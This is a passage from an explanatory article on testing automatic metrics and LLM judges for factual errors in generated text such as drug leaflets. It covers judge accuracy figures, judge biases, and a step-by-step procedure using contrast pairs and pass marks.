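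An added rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Such a rule can reject a correct text that rounds a figure, converts its units or writes it as a word.

### How many errors do LLM judges catch?

An LLM judge receives the candidate text with instructions, and usually also the source, a reference or a rubric. It can rate one text at a time or choose the better of two. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe choosing between two as more robust in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*. Judges have performed well so far. GPT-4o clearly separated negations from synonyms in Nikiema and colleagues' test, and a judge led the other scorers in the 2026 WMT results.

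The table gives Hobbs and Hinson's figures, from a sample of 2,992 claims, for how often current models catch unsupported claims when they have the source. The cheaper models are *decision models*, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted (%) | Unsupported claims caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model alone | 79.7 | 79.5 |
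| Decision model A alone | 89.5 | 67.8 |
| Decision model B alone | 89.0 | 66.6 |
| GauntletScore | 82.5 | 77.5 |

Even the strictest of these missed about one unsupported claim in five and rejected one supported claim in five. The false rejections matter more when errors are rare. If a hospital checked 1,000 claims, of which 20 were unsupported, the frontier model would catch 16 of the 20 at these rates and wrongly flag 199 of the other 980. Only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. That share could be higher in practice, because the benchmark may contain harder cases than ordinary leaflets do, but a person would still have to read the flagged claims.

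Finding the exact error is harder than deciding whether there is one. In the test by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors that experts had marked, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. The models in that test are now two years old, and the 2026 figures above are for the easier task of accepting or rejecting a claim.

How well a model finds errors also depends on the kind of error. *ReFACT* (2025) tested whether models could point to the wrong words in scientific answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.69 and 0.61 on two measures when the error was a negation, but 0.13 and 0.24 when it was a wrong entity, such as a name or a substance. Negations are among the hardest errors for similarity metrics to detect. When the models tried to correct the errors, several had BERTScores above 0.85, although few of their corrections were right.

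Without a source, a judge has to rely on what it learned in training. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports that models can find many errors that the surrounding text reveals, but have more trouble with errors that require knowledge of the world to detect. Two models with 8 billion parameters struggled overall.

### When the judge has learned the same thing

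A judge can miss an unsupported statement because the statement matches what the judge learned in training. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 missed errors from each of their four models. The most common kind for every model was information that was true but not in the source. For example, a source mentions a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds that the asteroid was Ryugu.

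They tested the explanation by replacing the true additions with false ones, such as moving a London protest to another British city. GPT-4o had missed all the true additions but caught 88.1% of the false ones. The instructions and source were the same, so the model was evidently using its own knowledge to decide what the source supported.

The additions in this test did little harm because they were true. False statements that many models have learned from the same web pages are more dangerous. If the model that wrote a leaflet and the model that checks it both learned an outdated dose, the checker may accept that dose even though the source gives a different one. Using a checker from another developer only partly reduces this risk because developers train on much of the same text.

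Judges also report errors that aren't there. The same four models often counted omitted facts as errors, although their instructions were to check only the statements in the summary. They also often rejected statements that a reader could deduce from the source.

### Bias and consistency

*How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) summarises several studies of bias from 2023 and 2024. LLM judges tended to prefer texts that were longer, appeared in a particular position in the prompt, or were written by the judge's own model. One judge preferred summaries by language models to those by people, regardless of quality. Others confused the criteria, for example by lowering a score for one quality because of a fault in another. These studies used older models, so the size of the biases may have changed, but a developer can easily test for each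 one. Showing the judge a pair of texts in both orders reveals a preference for position, and adding harmless sentences to the worse text reveals a preference for length.

Terentowicz and colleagues then studied judges that list errors, rate how serious each one is, and give a score from 1 to 5. They added an entry to the judge's list saying that a critical error ruined the whole text, and had the judge give the score again. When three open models judged the factual consistency of news summaries, the score stayed the same in 49%, 53% and 76% of cases. Some of these texts already had the lowest score, so the figures overstate the problem somewhat. But when a high score did fall, it did not reach the lowest value.

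This makes the list more useful than the score. A developer can calculate the score from the list with a fixed rule, such as failing any text with a critical error. Terentowicz and colleagues note that the metric TIGERScore calculates its score this way, by adding up penalties, though it agrees less well with human ratings.

Judges can also disagree with people about single texts while agreeing on average. The panel of three judges that Ha and colleagues used for medical conclusions gave average scores close to the human ones, but in one test the expected gap between the panel's score and the human score for a single conclusion ranged from about −1.4 to +2.0 points on a scale of 0 to 5. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model disagreed on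 up to 29%. At 12% per sentence, nearly half of all five-sentence summaries would contain at least one disagreement, if the disagreements are independent.

Language models and human graders can disagree even more on specialist texts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Another language model's grades differed substantially from those of the examiners, who said one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

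Unlike a BLEU score, a judge's verdict can change from one run to the next. Hobbs and Hinson ran their frontier model once per claim, so their figures don't show how often its verdicts would change. Before relying on a judge, a developer should run it several times on the same texts and count the verdicts that change. Averaging the runs would reduce this variation but would not remove a bias that all the runs share.

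### A procedure for testing a metric

These results come from particular tasks and models, so anyone choosing a metric for a new task has to test it on that task. The first step is to list the errors that would do harm. For drug leaflets, these might be a wrong dose, a reversed recommendation, a missing warning, an exaggerated benefit or the wrong group of patients. The list should include any errors the system has actually made.

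A good test of a metric has at least 50 contrast pairs for each kind of error. In each pair, the correct text should be a free paraphrase of the reference, and the incorrect one should be close to the reference except for the error. Comparing a text with a damaged copy of itself is too easy. In one such test that Chen and Eger cite, recent metrics mostly got over 95% right. A second set, in which both texts are equally close to the reference, also helps. A metric that passes only the second set can detect the error but gives too much weight to wording.

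The next step is to measure how often the metric scores the correct text higher, counting ties as failures. Reporting each kind of error separately matters because an average could hide a complete failure on doses. Small sets give rough estimates, so a metric that gets 45 of 50 pairs right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 78% and 97%.

The next step is to set a pass mark, because ranking two texts correctly isn't enough to decide whether to release one of them. You can use the scores from the pairs to see what each possible pass mark would let through. The figures below are invented.

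| Pass mark | Correct texts accepted | Incorrect texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| 0.7 | 86 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| 0.9 | 70 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

A hospital might choose a pass mark of 0.9 and accept that pharmacists will have to read many good leaflets. A company that summarises film reviews might choose 0.5. Both should test their choice on pairs they did not use to set it. The score of Hobbs and Hinson's checker fell only from 80.1% to 79.3% on new claims, but they had developed it on thousands of claims. Frias's correction for wording, fitted to far fewer, did not carry over to one new collection.

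The next step is to check real output by hand, including texts that the metric accepted. Reading only the flagged texts would reveal false alarms but none of the errors the metric missed. If a random sample of 300 accepted texts contains no serious error, the rate of serious errors among all accepted texts is probably below 1%.

Human annotators also miss errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, found that annotators reading a text for the first time missed both major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took 500 summaries that earlier annotators had judged consistent, had a language model suggest possible errors, and checked the suggestions themselves. They found real errors in 128 of the summaries. A language model is therefore useful for finding possible errors, as long as people decide which are real and also read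 the text themselves.

An evaluation should report meaning, emphasis and truth separately, because in a single average a leaflet's fluency and completeness could offset a wrong dose. For meaning, it should give the share of texts in which the source supports every claim, and list the claims that failed. For emphasis, it should give the share that include every required point and keep the source's limits and degree of certainty.

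To establish that a text is true, someone has to check its source against independent evidence, which an entailment model or claim checker can't do. If the source were one of Ha and colleagues' sets of reversed abstracts, the model or checker would probably accept the false conclusions drawn from them, because the abstracts support those conclusions.
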